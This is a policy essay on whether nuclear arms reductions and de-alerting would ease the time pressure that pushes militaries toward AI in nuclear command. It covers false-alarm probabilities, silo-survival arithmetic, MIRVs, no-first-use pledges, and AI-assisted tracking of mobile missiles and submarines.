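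O'Brien's objections are strong against the claim that new missiles have changed everything, but weaker on the older problem, because the threat in the submarine column of the table above does not require hypersonic weapons. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats and North Korea's growing arsenal. By then the United States had promised to keep a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with software that selects the response.

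Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is the clearest example of an argument for automating launch because warning times are short, though it came from two analysts and not from a government. Before turning to AI, they considered alternatives, including a force that could absorb a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They objected that this would mean radically changing the US modernisation plan and accepting many American deaths before any response, but they agreed that it would address the same problem. Even the best-known advocates of automation thus accept that harder-to-destroy forces are a substitute for it, and their argument does not require fewer weapons.

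Official documents connect time pressure to a milder kind of automation. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for new technology to display and analyse information for the president. According to Chambers and colleagues, the military approved the requirements for such a tool that year and the Air Force began to develop it. They consider better decision support one way to relieve time pressure, because a president who understands the situation sooner has longer to think. Such a tool need not use machine learning, and the president still makes the decision.

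Reductions would probably not remove the fear of a strike on the leadership unless they went almost to zero. A few warheads could destroy a capital and the main command posts, and accurate conventional missiles might do some of the same damage. If Russia and the United States each cut their deployed warheads from almost 1,800 to 300, both would still have many times the number needed for such a strike. The fear depends more on how close and fast the missiles are, and on whether the command system would survive, than on how many there are.

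### Pressures that come from elsewhere

Militaries also automate because they collect more data than people can read. O'Brien cites a finding from 2014 that the US Navy was using as little as 5 per cent of the data its sensors gathered. Only about a fifth of the information analysts retrieved was relevant to their task. The problem is older than AI. In 1962 US intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, US commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing the photographs implied that the ship had delivered warheads there.

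O'Brien believes that software able to make such connections quickly would be "absolutely invaluable" in a crisis. States would still face pressure to build it even after complete nuclear disarmament, because most of the data comes from conventional forces and intelligence agencies. Correll's predecessor, General Cotton, also valued AI for handling data, according to *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). He saw it as a way to automate collection, streamline processing and share data faster with allies.

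Replacing old equipment also creates pressure to automate. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) notes that many US command systems are still analogue and that their replacements will probably run on software. Engineers replacing a system have an obvious opportunity to add AI, even if nobody needs a faster decision. The change may also accidentally remove human checks. In the old systems, people verify information at several levels, partly because the machines cannot. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) recommends that new US systems reproduce these human tasks and leave out unnecessary software functions.

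Even after deep cuts, a state with fifty warheads would need a command system, and its equipment would still age, but the cuts could change what the state asks its contractors to build. If the United States had no silo missiles, for example, it could accept a system that took hours to send an order, provided the system survived an attack.

Wehsener and colleagues also studied the fear of falling behind a rival, in research for the US State Department that included interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise. They concluded that the wish to be first, and a "race to the bottom" on safety, might spread the use of AI in nuclear systems. Saltini and Pan expect that states which consider themselves weaker may accept more risk from AI if it offers faster decisions or a way to catch up. This can happen even if the rival has not automated. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a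 state is putting AI into its nuclear command, or considering it, could be destabilising.

This fear is partly about nuclear forces, particularly if a state worries that AI will help an enemy find its hidden missiles. But states also compete over AI for conventional war and for economic reasons. Equal cuts in warheads would not help either side judge how good the other's software was. Cuts that left one side feeling weaker could even make it more interested in AI.

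Some evidence suggests that the people involved would resist automation. Players in the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues trusted human advisers more than AI tools and discounted the tools' output. Shanahan expects nearly the opposite in a real crisis, because stress and lack of time strengthen automation bias. One exercise is not enough to settle the question, and its players knew little about AI. Wehsener and colleagues leave open whether familiarity would change the players' attitude.

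Short warning time explains some kinds of automation much better than others. It is the main argument for automating a launch and one reason to give the president better displays. It is only one of several reasons to have software merge intelligence data, and it has little to do with predicting when parts will fail. Relieving the time pressure would help because it would mainly weaken the case for the uses that worry people most, but AI could still enter nuclear systems in many other ways.

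### False alarms and the value of a second check

Several times during the Cold War, warning systems falsely indicated attacks. In November 1979, a training tape made US computers show a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip did the same. Both times, officers checked with the warning stations instead of trusting the display, and found that the sensors had detected no missiles.

The Soviet case of September 1983 depended more on one man, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. As Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, he was on duty near Moscow when the Oko satellite system reported five US missiles with its highest level of confidence. His instructions were to report the attack at once, but he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. Petrov knew that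 Oko could fail, and he later explained that he also could not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Nazir and Imtiaz overstate the danger when they say a Soviet strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had passed the warning on. His superiors would still have had to decide, and Soviet ground radars would have detected no missiles. Chambers and colleagues are much less alarmed by the American record and worry more about a president misreading a real conflict. They point out that officers identified every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision, and that the military has since added safeguards. But a handful of serious alarms that ended well is too few to show that the chance of failure is very small.

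Petrov's doubts made statistical sense, as a simple calculation shows. The real rates are secret or unknown, so these numbers are invented:

- On any given day, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000.
- The warning system raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days.
- If there is an attack, the system detects it 99 per cent of the time.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms. The system would almost certainly detect the attack, so about one alarm in 101 would be real. Even with a system this good, a leader who sees an alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent, and launching on that alarm alone would start a war by mistake 99 times out of 100.

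Now suppose a second, independent sensor checks each alarm, confirming 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirming 1 per cent of false alarms. It would confirm about one of the 100 false alarms and almost certainly the real attack. A confirmed alarm therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent before the check. A third independent check of the same quality would raise that to about 99 per cent.

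The most dangerous effect of a short deadline is that it removes checks. Even if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, a single alarm would still mean only about a 9 per cent chance of attack. Confirmation from a second sensor helps much more, but it takes time. In Blair's timeline, the radars report between 9 and 14 minutes after the satellites. An attack by land-based missiles leaves barely enough time for this, and a close submarine attack may not leave enough.

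The example also shows why checks have to be independent. If the second sensor relies on the same faulty computer or the same training tape as the first, it will always confirm the false alarm and give the leader no new information. Lin's imagined AI, which merges all the sensor data into one assessment, has this weakness. Real cases to train on are also scarce, and the Arms Control Association warns that a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn to react to features that mean nothing in practice. Two models trained on the same simulations could make the same mistake.

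If a crisis raised the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would mean about a 50 per cent chance that an attack was under way, and one confirmation would raise that to about 99 per cent. Leaders are right to take warnings more seriously when tensions are high. But their reading of a warning then depends as much on their estimate of the tension as on the sensors, and that estimate is hard to get right in a crisis. False alarms may also be more common when both sides have put their forces on alert and are moving them around.

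Saltini and Pan want governments to estimate the risk of an accidental nuclear launch using a method from civil nuclear power, where engineers map each sequence of failures that could cause an accident and estimate its probability. For nuclear command, one sequence might begin with an AI reporting a threat that does not exist. Other systems might correct the error, or an officer might check the original data. The risk is the probability that all these safeguards fail. Governments could agree to keep the total risk of an accidental launch below, say, 1 in 10 million a year. Nobody has the data to calculate such a figure with confidence. Saltini and Pan accept that the attempt may fail, but think it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

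Automation can also gain time. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which a command system would slow down automatically when its inputs looked abnormal, much as Petrov did on his own judgement. Software could also do the routine steps of an assessment faster, leaving time for another check. Whether a military uses the time that way depends on its orders. If it still plans to launch silo missiles before they are hit, it may lose them by delaying, so the officers who write the requirements will have a reason to leave the delay out.

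## Whether smaller or less alert forces would ease the pressure

The causal argument for arms reductions assumes that they would give leaders more time. In the United States, time is short mainly because a president who waits might lose the missiles in silos. Reductions would help if they removed these missiles or made an attack on them less likely to succeed. That depends on how many weapons each side gives up, which ones, and how quickly crews can launch the rest.

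### Counting the silos that survive

A short formula captures the basic problem. Suppose a state has S silos, an attacker aims k warheads at each, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying its target. If every warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others, the expected number of surviving silos is:

S(1 − p)^k

An attacker with 800 warheads can aim two at each of 400 silos, about the number of land-based missiles the United States planned to keep under New START. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. If p is 0.8, this happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), leaving about 16 silos. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the two forces.

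| Silos | Attacking warheads | Expected survivors | Share surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | 16 | 4% | About 1 in 12 million |
| 200 | 400 | 8 | 4% | About 1 in 3,500 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.8 | 4% | 44% |
| 400 | 400 | 80 | 20% | Practically zero |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 60% | Zero |

If both sides halve their forces, the defender still loses 96 per cent of its silos if it waits out an attack, so its leader has about as much reason as before to launch on warning. If only the attacker cuts its forces, to 200 warheads, it can target only half of the defender's 400 silos. About 40 of those survive, along with the 200 it could not target. The ratio of attacking warheads to silos matters much more than the totals, and a treaty that cuts both sides in proportion leaves this ratio unchanged.

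At very low numbers, the totals also matter. With 20 silos and 40 attacking warheads, an average of 4 per cent of the silos still survive, but the attacker has a 44 per cent chance of destroying them all. Proportional cuts that deep could increase the pressure on a state that kept all its weapons in silos.

Greater accuracy can also outweigh cuts. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the attack with 800 warheads leaves 4 silos instead of 16. The United States and Russia may differ by this much. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, estimated that a Russian silo was only a quarter as likely as a US one to survive an attack by two warheads, because Russian missiles were less accurate.

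The formula ignores submarines on patrol, mobile missiles and bombers, so a state with 16 surviving silos may have hundreds of other surviving weapons. It also ignores attacks on command posts, which could leave intact missiles without orders. It assumes that warheads succeed or fail independently, but a shared guidance fault could make many of them miss together. For the United States, submarines make the pressure weaker than the silo figures suggest, but they do not make proportional cuts any better at relieving it.

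More detailed modeling supports the same concern. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) compared a first strike on the forces of 2005 with one on hypothetical forces of 500 alert warheads on each side. Fewer Russian missiles survived with the smaller forces. He concluded that if the two governments thought they had to be ready to launch on warning before such cuts, they would still think so afterwards.

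Blair, Esin and colleagues (2010) reported a hopeful result in *Smaller and Safer*. The team, which included three retired Russian officers, simulated nuclear exchanges at least 100 times for each set of assumptions. They found that the United States and Russia could each go down to 1,000 warheads, or even 500, take them all off alert and still deter each other.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies are based on different forces. Podvig assumed that Russia would keep cutting as it had for the previous decade, which would leave few submarines at sea and many warheads on a few silo missiles. Blair and his colleagues gave each side equal numbers of silo missiles with one warhead each. Podvig agreed that a restructured Russian force would be much harder to destroy, but thought it extremely unlikely that Russia would build one, since its military had already rejected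 most of the changes. Both studies therefore imply that the choice of weapons matters more than the number.

They also consider only two countries. *To Deter and Assure*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative US think tank, argues that the US arsenal is already too small to compete with two nuclear peers, Russia and China. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, raises the idea of a voluntary limit of 700 ready missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China. Even if AEI's conclusion is wrong, any two of the three countries would together have twice as many launchers as the third under an equal limit, so equality would not reassure a government that feared a joint attack.

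### What the cuts since the Cold War changed

The world has already made very large cuts to its nuclear arsenals. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, treaties helped to reduce the global total from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. According to Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, the US stockpile once exceeded 30,000 warheads and the Russian one 40,000, and both have since shrunk by almost 90 per cent.

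The United States and Russia both kept the option to launch on warning throughout. According to a US policy document quoted by Podvig, the United States "does not rely on its capability for launch on warning", but having the capability "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes and enhances deterrence". Russia has never disclosed how much it relies on the option, but it continued to maintain and upgrade the early-warning system that makes it possible.

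The number of weapons on alert fell. General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, said in March 1998 that the United States had a little over 2,300 weapons on alert. It had 6,300 strategic warheads at the time. He expected fewer than 1,000 on alert under the next treaty and fewer than 700 under the one after that. Kristensen and McKinzie noted that each number was about a third of the planned force. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the United States and Russia had kept about a third of their strategic weapons ready to launch for almost half a century. The cuts reduced the number of weapons that could be fired by mistake, but they did not give a president more time to consider a warning.

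The number of warheads on alert seems to have stopped falling recently. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that about 1,940 were on alert worldwide in 2012. Kristensen and Korda estimate 2,100 to 2,200 for January 2026, although global stockpiles shrank over that period. The apparent rise may come from better information or different assumptions. Russian readiness is especially hard to judge. In 2009 the commander of Russia's missile forces claimed that at least 96 per cent of missiles could be ready within several dozen seconds, but retired officers gave Kristensen and McKinzie much lower figures, including about 15 per cent for one type of mobile missile.

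The biggest change in readiness came from decisions that no treaty required. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert and ordered shorter-range nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines. He chose not to negotiate first, arguing that long talks would only keep some of these weapons in service. Eight days later the Soviet Union announced similar steps, including storing its bombers' weapons in depots. NATO relaxed the readiness of its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. In 1998 Britain announced that its submarine on patrol would need days of notice to fire, up from minutes.

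Kristensen and McKinzie count these as successful cases of de-alerting. None proved destabilising, and several came before large reductions. The United States, for example, brought naval weapons ashore and later retired nearly all of them. This is relevant to the claim that governments should negotiate reductions first, because in the early 1990s lower readiness often came before cuts and made them easier.

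But the 1991 measures did little about the deadline. Bombers never caused it, because they can take off on warning and turn back. The US silo missiles that remained in service were kept on alert, and in 2012 about 98 per cent of them could launch within five minutes of the president's order. A 1994 agreement to aim US and Russian missiles at the open ocean made less difference than it appeared to. Strategic Command accepted it as "an easy-to-reverse action" because crews could reload the real targets within minutes.

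One explanation for the persistence of high alert is that the purpose of the weapons never changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence* attributes it to war plans that still require the United States to be able to destroy Russian nuclear forces on the ground. A force with that mission has to be ready at all times, whatever its size. The report recommends cutting missions as well as warheads. A Carnegie Endowment book (2025) also rejects arms control "focused solely on numbers", though it assumes that nuclear deterrence will remain.

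### Missiles with several warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that share a missile but fly to separate targets. They make an attack on silos more efficient, and they also make the silos that hold them more attractive targets. If each attacking warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying a silo, two warheads aimed at a silo with a single-warhead missile will destroy 0.96 enemy warheads on average, so the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys. If the missile carries ten warheads, the same two will destroy 9.6 on average.

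When both sides have 400 silo missiles with one warhead each, neither can aim two warheads at every enemy silo. An attacker that fired all 400 would leave about 80 enemy silos intact and have no silo missiles left. If each missile had three warheads, about 270 missiles could aim two warheads at every silo, leaving the attacker about 130 in reserve. Removing multiple warheads (MIRVs) from silo missiles therefore lowers the ratio of warheads to targets, which proportional cuts leave unchanged.

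START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Podvig writes that the ban was among the treaty's most criticised provisions in Russia. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II in response. The Russian military accepted the US withdrawal partly because it could then keep its MIRVs, which let a state match a richer rival's warheads without building as many missiles.

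The United States later removed most of the extra warheads from its silo missiles anyway, mainly between 2005 and 2009, though it kept the ability to put them back. Russia did not do the same. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has 324 nuclear-armed land-based missiles with about 892 deployed warheads, or nearly three per missile.

Kristensen and McKinzie calculated in 2012 that Russia would need about 943 warheads to attack US nuclear forces, more than the 893 it had on alert. The United States would need only 516 to attack Russia's, and had 921 on alert. If these estimates are right, a first strike threatened Russia far more than it did the United States, even though their total forces were roughly equal. The United States could relieve some of the pressure on Russia by acting alone, because that pressure comes from American weapons.

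Since New START expired, the trend has been towards more warheads on each missile. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), which is based on interviews, reports estimates that the United States could deploy 1,900 more warheads within a decade. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest increase because China's growing force contains more targets. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) suggests that Russia may also add warheads to existing missiles because this is faster and cheaper than building new ones.

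The pressure that extra warheads create depends on where a state puts them. If the United States adds them to silo missiles, an attacker will gain more by destroying each silo. If it puts them on submarines, they will not add to the time pressure on the president, but Russian and Chinese leaders may see a greater threat to their silos. Kristensen and McKinzie write that China decided to develop mobile missiles after its leaders became worried about accurate US submarine-launched missiles in the Pacific.

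Changing the mix of weapons can also directly lengthen warning time. As Drozdenko notes, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles that could reach their targets in less than ten minutes. It removed only a small part of the two arsenals, but it eased the fear that leads governments to consider automatic retaliation. The treaty ended in 2019, and Russia has since deployed an intermediate-range missile in Belarus, the Oreshnik, which can carry several nuclear or conventional warheads.

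### Retiring land-based missiles

The United States could remove its own "use them or lose them" problem by retiring its silo missiles. A commission recommended this in 2012, led by General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces. Its members argued that missiles kept ready for quick launch "impose a severe constraint on presidential deliberation and choice" in a crisis. Cartwright had to defend the alert posture when he was commander, and he changed his position only after he retired.

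Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2001 nuclear policy, told Congress nearly the opposite, that a land-based missile gives the president "the most time to consider options because it is prompt". This is true while no attack is on its way, because a president whose missiles can launch in minutes does not need to decide days ahead whether to prepare them. But once warning sensors indicate an attack, the president can keep the missiles in their silos only by accepting that many of them may be destroyed.

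A better argument for silos, which follows from the survivor formula, is that an enemy would need about 800 warheads to attack 400 of them. That is a large share of any arsenal, and a surprise attack of that size would be unmistakable. Without silos, an enemy could destroy a handful of submarine and bomber bases with far fewer warheads. A government might then worry more about a small, sudden strike on those bases and on its command posts.

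But such a strike would miss the submarines at sea. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a 2012 US Defense Department report which concluded that Russia could not prevent devastating retaliation even with forces well above the New START limits, mainly because of these submarines. The enemy would have used fewer warheads but would suffer the same response. The case for retiring silos is therefore strong as long as submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. If either became doubtful, a state without silos would have fewer weapons to retaliate with.

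Neither the United States nor Russia plans to give up silo-based missiles. The United States is developing a new one, the Sentinel. Kristensen and Korda report that it is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget. Because of the delay, the Minuteman III missiles will stay in service until at least 2050. Podvig saw no sign in Russian debates of a shift towards submarines, and Russia is still building new land-based missiles.

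### Ways to take missiles off alert

Some de-alerting methods take much longer to reverse than others. The table combines estimates by Kristensen and McKinzie and by Blair and his colleagues with the 72-hour lock proposed by the disarmament group Global Zero. The description of the lock comes from a critic writing in War on the Rocks.

| Measure | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Minutes |
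| Disable the launch circuits in silos | Hours |
| Lock missiles so that they cannot launch | At least 72 hours |
| Store warheads away from their missiles | Days to weeks, or longer |

The choice of method matters because a land-based missile attack takes up to 30 minutes. A method that takes hours to reverse makes launching on warning physically impossible, so a false alarm cannot lead to a launch before people discover the mistake. It also removes any reason for a president to decide within minutes. Re-aiming missiles at the ocean provides neither benefit.

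The main objection is that de-alerting could cause a race to rearm missiles during a crisis. If two hostile states have removed the warheads from their missiles and one sees signs that the other is putting them back, it may start doing the same. Whichever state finishes first will briefly have usable missiles while the other does not, and may be tempted to attack before it loses that advantage. The US government gave this reason in 2010 for keeping its missiles on alert.

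Britain raised a related concern in 1998, when it rejected proposals to keep its submarines in port and store their warheads on land. It argued that sending a submarine to sea during a crisis could escalate it, and that removing warheads from missiles could force a government into "earlier and hastier decision making" if the situation grew worse. Britain has plenty of time to decide only because its submarine is already at sea with its missiles loaded. Storing the warheads on land would give leaders more time before a launch, but they might face a new deadline for deciding whether to prepare for one.

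Supporters of de-alerting reply that this race is already possible. In a crisis, the US plans to send more submarines to sea, disperse bombers and load extra warheads, and Russia has similar plans. Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* argues that today's postures are the ones prone to "break-neck re-alerting". This is a fair answer to the claim that alert forces prevent races. It does not prove that the danger would stay the same after de-alerting, because each side can now retaliate with ready missiles while it prepares the rest.

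To see how much an attacker could gain by readying its weapons first, Kristensen and McKinzie also imagined that all US and Russian strategic weapons were off alert and that one side secretly prepared its own and attacked. About 37 Russian silo warheads would survive an American strike, and about 88 American silo warheads would survive a Russian one. Using a US military computer model, they estimated that 37 Russian warheads on American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties.

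They then tried a deliberately unstable case. Two countries have ten silo missiles each, with ten warheads on every missile, all off alert. The attacker needs only two missiles to aim two warheads at each enemy silo, which leaves each silo a 5 per cent chance of surviving. There is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one enemy missile survives (1 − 0.95^10), and it could destroy ten cities. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also argues, more generally, that even a small chance of one weapon surviving may be enough to deter an attack.

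These numbers should deter a leader who is choosing between war and peace. But a leader who is convinced that the enemy is about to attack must choose between retaliation by 37 warheads and an attack by several hundred, and striking first might seem less terrible. The danger of a race comes from the belief that an attack is imminent, and we cannot use models of surviving weapons to estimate how likely a leader is to form that belief.

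Blair and his colleagues tried to design forces that would make a race pointless. Each side would have a first group of single-warhead silo missiles that crews could make ready in hours, and a second group of submarines, mobile missiles and other weapons that would take weeks or months. An attacker that prepared in secret would use more warheads than it destroyed, and the surviving missiles could still hit its cities. In the simulations, more than 100 cities remained exposed to retaliation even with only 500 warheads on each side. The team published a fuller version in a peer-reviewed journal as *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011).

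The design depends on conditions that were easier to imagine in 2010. Neither side could have more than about 100 advanced missile interceptors, and Russia would have to replace its MIRVed silo missiles. The paper also describes cuts below 1,000 warheads as hard to imagine while China is expanding its arsenal, as it is now. The model shows that forces kept off alert could be stable in theory, but it doesn't show that today's forces would be stable if governments simply took them off alert.

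The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) offered a simpler way to avoid a race. If the United States removed rapid-launch options from its war plans, it would have no reason to put its silo missiles back on alert in a crisis. It would rely on its submarines, which do not face the same threat, and it could make this change without waiting for Russia. This would work only if a president left the missiles off alert when war seemed close and advisers were urging that they be put back on.

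Podvig preferred that both sides keep all their missiles at low readiness without revealing which ones were ready at any moment. Neither side could then see the other re-alerting, so neither would be prompted to race. In CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, he added that de-alerting reduces accidents even if nobody can verify it, because a missile without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war by mistake. Forgoing verification would also avoid the intrusive inspections that both militaries dislike.

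A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005) pointed out that if neither side can see what the other is doing, ordinary military activity in a crisis might look like re-alerting, whereas openness would provide some reassurance. The post also reported a concern that the armed forces would take an order to reverse de-alerting, even a secret one, as a sign that their leaders expected war, and might react in ways nobody had planned. Secrecy is probably better for preventing accidents in peacetime, while openness is better for reducing suspicion in a crisis.

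It is hard to say who is right about the danger of a race. Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed many US studies and found that almost none analysed the crisis that opponents of de-alerting warn about. As far as they could tell, those that did were secret. Critics can reasonably answer that the public models come from supporters of de-alerting, who have to guess at the real forces and plans. Kristensen and McKinzie's best argument may be that a race lasting three months is much better than one lasting three hours, because leaders would have longer to talk and correct mistakes.

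### No-first-use pledges

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only after an enemy has used them. China has made this pledge, and India has made it with some exceptions. The Soviet Union also made it during the Cold War, but Western governments were sceptical, and most analysts think Russia abandoned it in its 1993 military doctrine.

A no-first-use pledge could ease time pressure by making a surprise attack seem less likely. A leader who believed this would be right to give an alarm less weight, because it would more probably be false. But the other side has to believe the pledge, and a state can break it without warning. The pledge is more believable if the state also stores its warheads apart from its missiles or gives up weapons suited to a first strike. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* combines a pledge with changes to forces, recommending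 that the US deploy about 1,000 strategic warheads, take missiles off high alert, and either adopt no first use or declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter or answer nuclear attack.

A no-first-use pledge does not rule out launching on warning. A leader who retaliates after a false alarm will believe that the enemy attacked first and that the pledge therefore allows a response. To rule it out, a state would have to pledge not to launch until a weapon had exploded. That would be easy for a state with submarines at sea but hard for one that depended on silos.

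China has proposed that all five nuclear-weapon states adopt its policy of no first use. ECFR notes that critics call such a pledge unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Many US allies rely on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons first if they were losing a conventional war. If they stopped trusting that protection, some might consider building their own weapons, so the pledge could create new problems for nonproliferation while easing others.

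### Would militaries want less automation?

None of these studies measures whether arms cuts or lower alert levels lead a military to automate less. Any link has to be inferred from motives, such as the Soviet Union's fear of losing its command system, which led it to build Perimeter. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an analysis of automated nuclear systems, connects this fear to faster and stealthier weapons, not to the size of arsenals.

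If that is right, removing silos or taking them off alert should ease the pressure more than proportional cuts would. Halving both arsenals would not lengthen Blair's timeline. Retiring the silos or adopting a launch procedure that took 72 hours would remove its deadline, and software meant to recommend a response within six minutes would then be much less useful. Removing MIRVs would have a weaker effect, because the deadline would remain but leaders would have less reason to expect the massive attack that makes it matter.

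Even in theory, taking missiles off alert would ease the pressure only partly. It would not protect a capital or its command posts, so a government might still want automatic retaliation in case its leaders were killed. The government might also need more surveillance, because analysts would have to watch storage sites, roads and submarine bases continuously to know whether an enemy was putting warheads back on its missiles. AI is well suited to sorting through the images. Some of this work would be harmless, but asking a model whether the movements meant that the enemy intended to attack would be riskier.

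The Soviet Union tried something similar during the Cold War with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of a US first strike and was meant to give warning before any missile was in the air. Slower launch procedures might even make such forecasts more valuable, because a state that needed three days to prepare its missiles would want at least three days' warning of an attack.

In New Paradigms Forum's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, treats de-alerting as one of several ways to give leaders more time to decide. This approach might attract officials who reject de-alerting, but it also makes automation an alternative to it. A military could say that it didn't need to take its missiles off alert because faster analysis of warning data had already given the president two more minutes. Those two minutes would help,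 but the president would still face a deadline, and the extra time might depend on software that nobody had tested in a real attack.

The available comparisons are weak, but they suggest that low alert does not keep AI out of nuclear forces altogether. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, and US bombers have been off nuclear alert since 1991, yet Saalman found signs of AI in both forces. Lower alert could still reduce demand for the most dangerous kinds of automation, since most of the uses she lists, such as missile guidance and bomber maintenance, have little to do with launching within minutes. But those uses make it unlikely that de-alerting would greatly reduce the use of AI in nuclear forces overall.

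A better test would follow one military before and after a change in readiness. Britain lengthened its notice to fire from minutes to days, and NATO relaxed the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft twice. Records of what their planners then asked contractors to build might show whether demand for faster warning and decision tools fell. But these changes predate modern machine learning, and many of the records are probably still secret.

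## How AI could make states unwilling to reduce

The causal argument for reductions is that militaries will have less reason to automate if states cut their nuclear forces or slow them down. But AI could also make states less willing to reduce. If AI helps a state find its opponent's mobile missiles and submarines, the opponent can no longer rely on a small hidden force to survive an attack. It may build more weapons, disperse them more widely or prepare to launch them on warning. A government that insisted on reductions before limits on AI would then be asking its rival to accept cuts that AI had made more dangerous.

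Most of this AI would be outside nuclear command. Conventional forces and intelligence agencies would use it to sort images and sensor data, so a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not restrict it.

### The argument from better sensors

The US political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) gave the argument its modern form by arguing in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, explains that states keep their weapons safe by hardening them, hiding them, or having so many that some will survive. In 1985, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 per cent, or 99 per cent with two warheads. They argued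 that hiding was also becoming harder, because of better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and because computers could process the data faster. And governments had given up much of the safety of large numbers by cutting their arsenals after the Cold War.

Lieber and Press concluded that further reductions could be destabilising. A treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves an opponent fewer targets to destroy, while that opponent's conventional weapons, missile defences and submarine-hunting forces keep growing. They expected states behind in this technology to resist such treaties. They also advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

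Lieber and Press's advice to the United States is more debatable than their diagnosis, because better US counterforce weapons would give other states more reason to build weapons. They accepted that this could cause an arms race, but thought one was nearly inevitable because the United States would keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war, and the same equipment can threaten nuclear forces. AI was only a small part of their case. The positions of silos were already known, and silos became more vulnerable mainly because weapons became more accurate.

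Even Kimball, a leading supporter of disarmament, told the Nobel laureates' assembly that AI monitoring of nuclear forces, together with autonomous weapons that can wait near them, could lead states to strike first in a crisis or to enlarge their arsenals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise described a build-up as one way to offset better tracking. The disagreement is mainly about how well the tracking would work.

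### How software could combine the sensors

No single sensor can follow a mobile launcher all day. A tracking system would have to combine several, roughly as follows:

1. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, take images of the base where the launchers park. Software compares each image with earlier ones and reports which vehicles have left.
2. Other satellites pick up radio transmissions from the launchers or their command vehicles. If several satellites receive the same signal, software can calculate where it came from.
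3. Radar in a different mode detects vehicles moving along the roads from tiny shifts in the frequency of the echo.
4. When the sky is clear, a satellite photographs the area, and a trained model tries to tell launchers from lorries.
5. Software merges these reports into an estimate of each launcher's position and directs the next satellite to the most likely place.

Such a system has become much cheaper to build. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares current satellites with a system of 21 radar satellites that the US Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. That system would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years, and would have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. They show finer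 detail, but each covers ground about a hundred times more slowly than the satellites in the 2007 study, so continuous coverage of the Earth would take hundreds or thousands of them. No team of analysts could look through so many images, so AI would be needed to search them. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to search for hidden nuclear missiles.

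Finding submarines requires other sensors. Navies listen for a submarine's propeller and machinery with underwater microphones on the seabed, towed behind ships or in buoys. Machine learning could help separate these faint sounds from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. Magnetometers can also detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but only from short distances.

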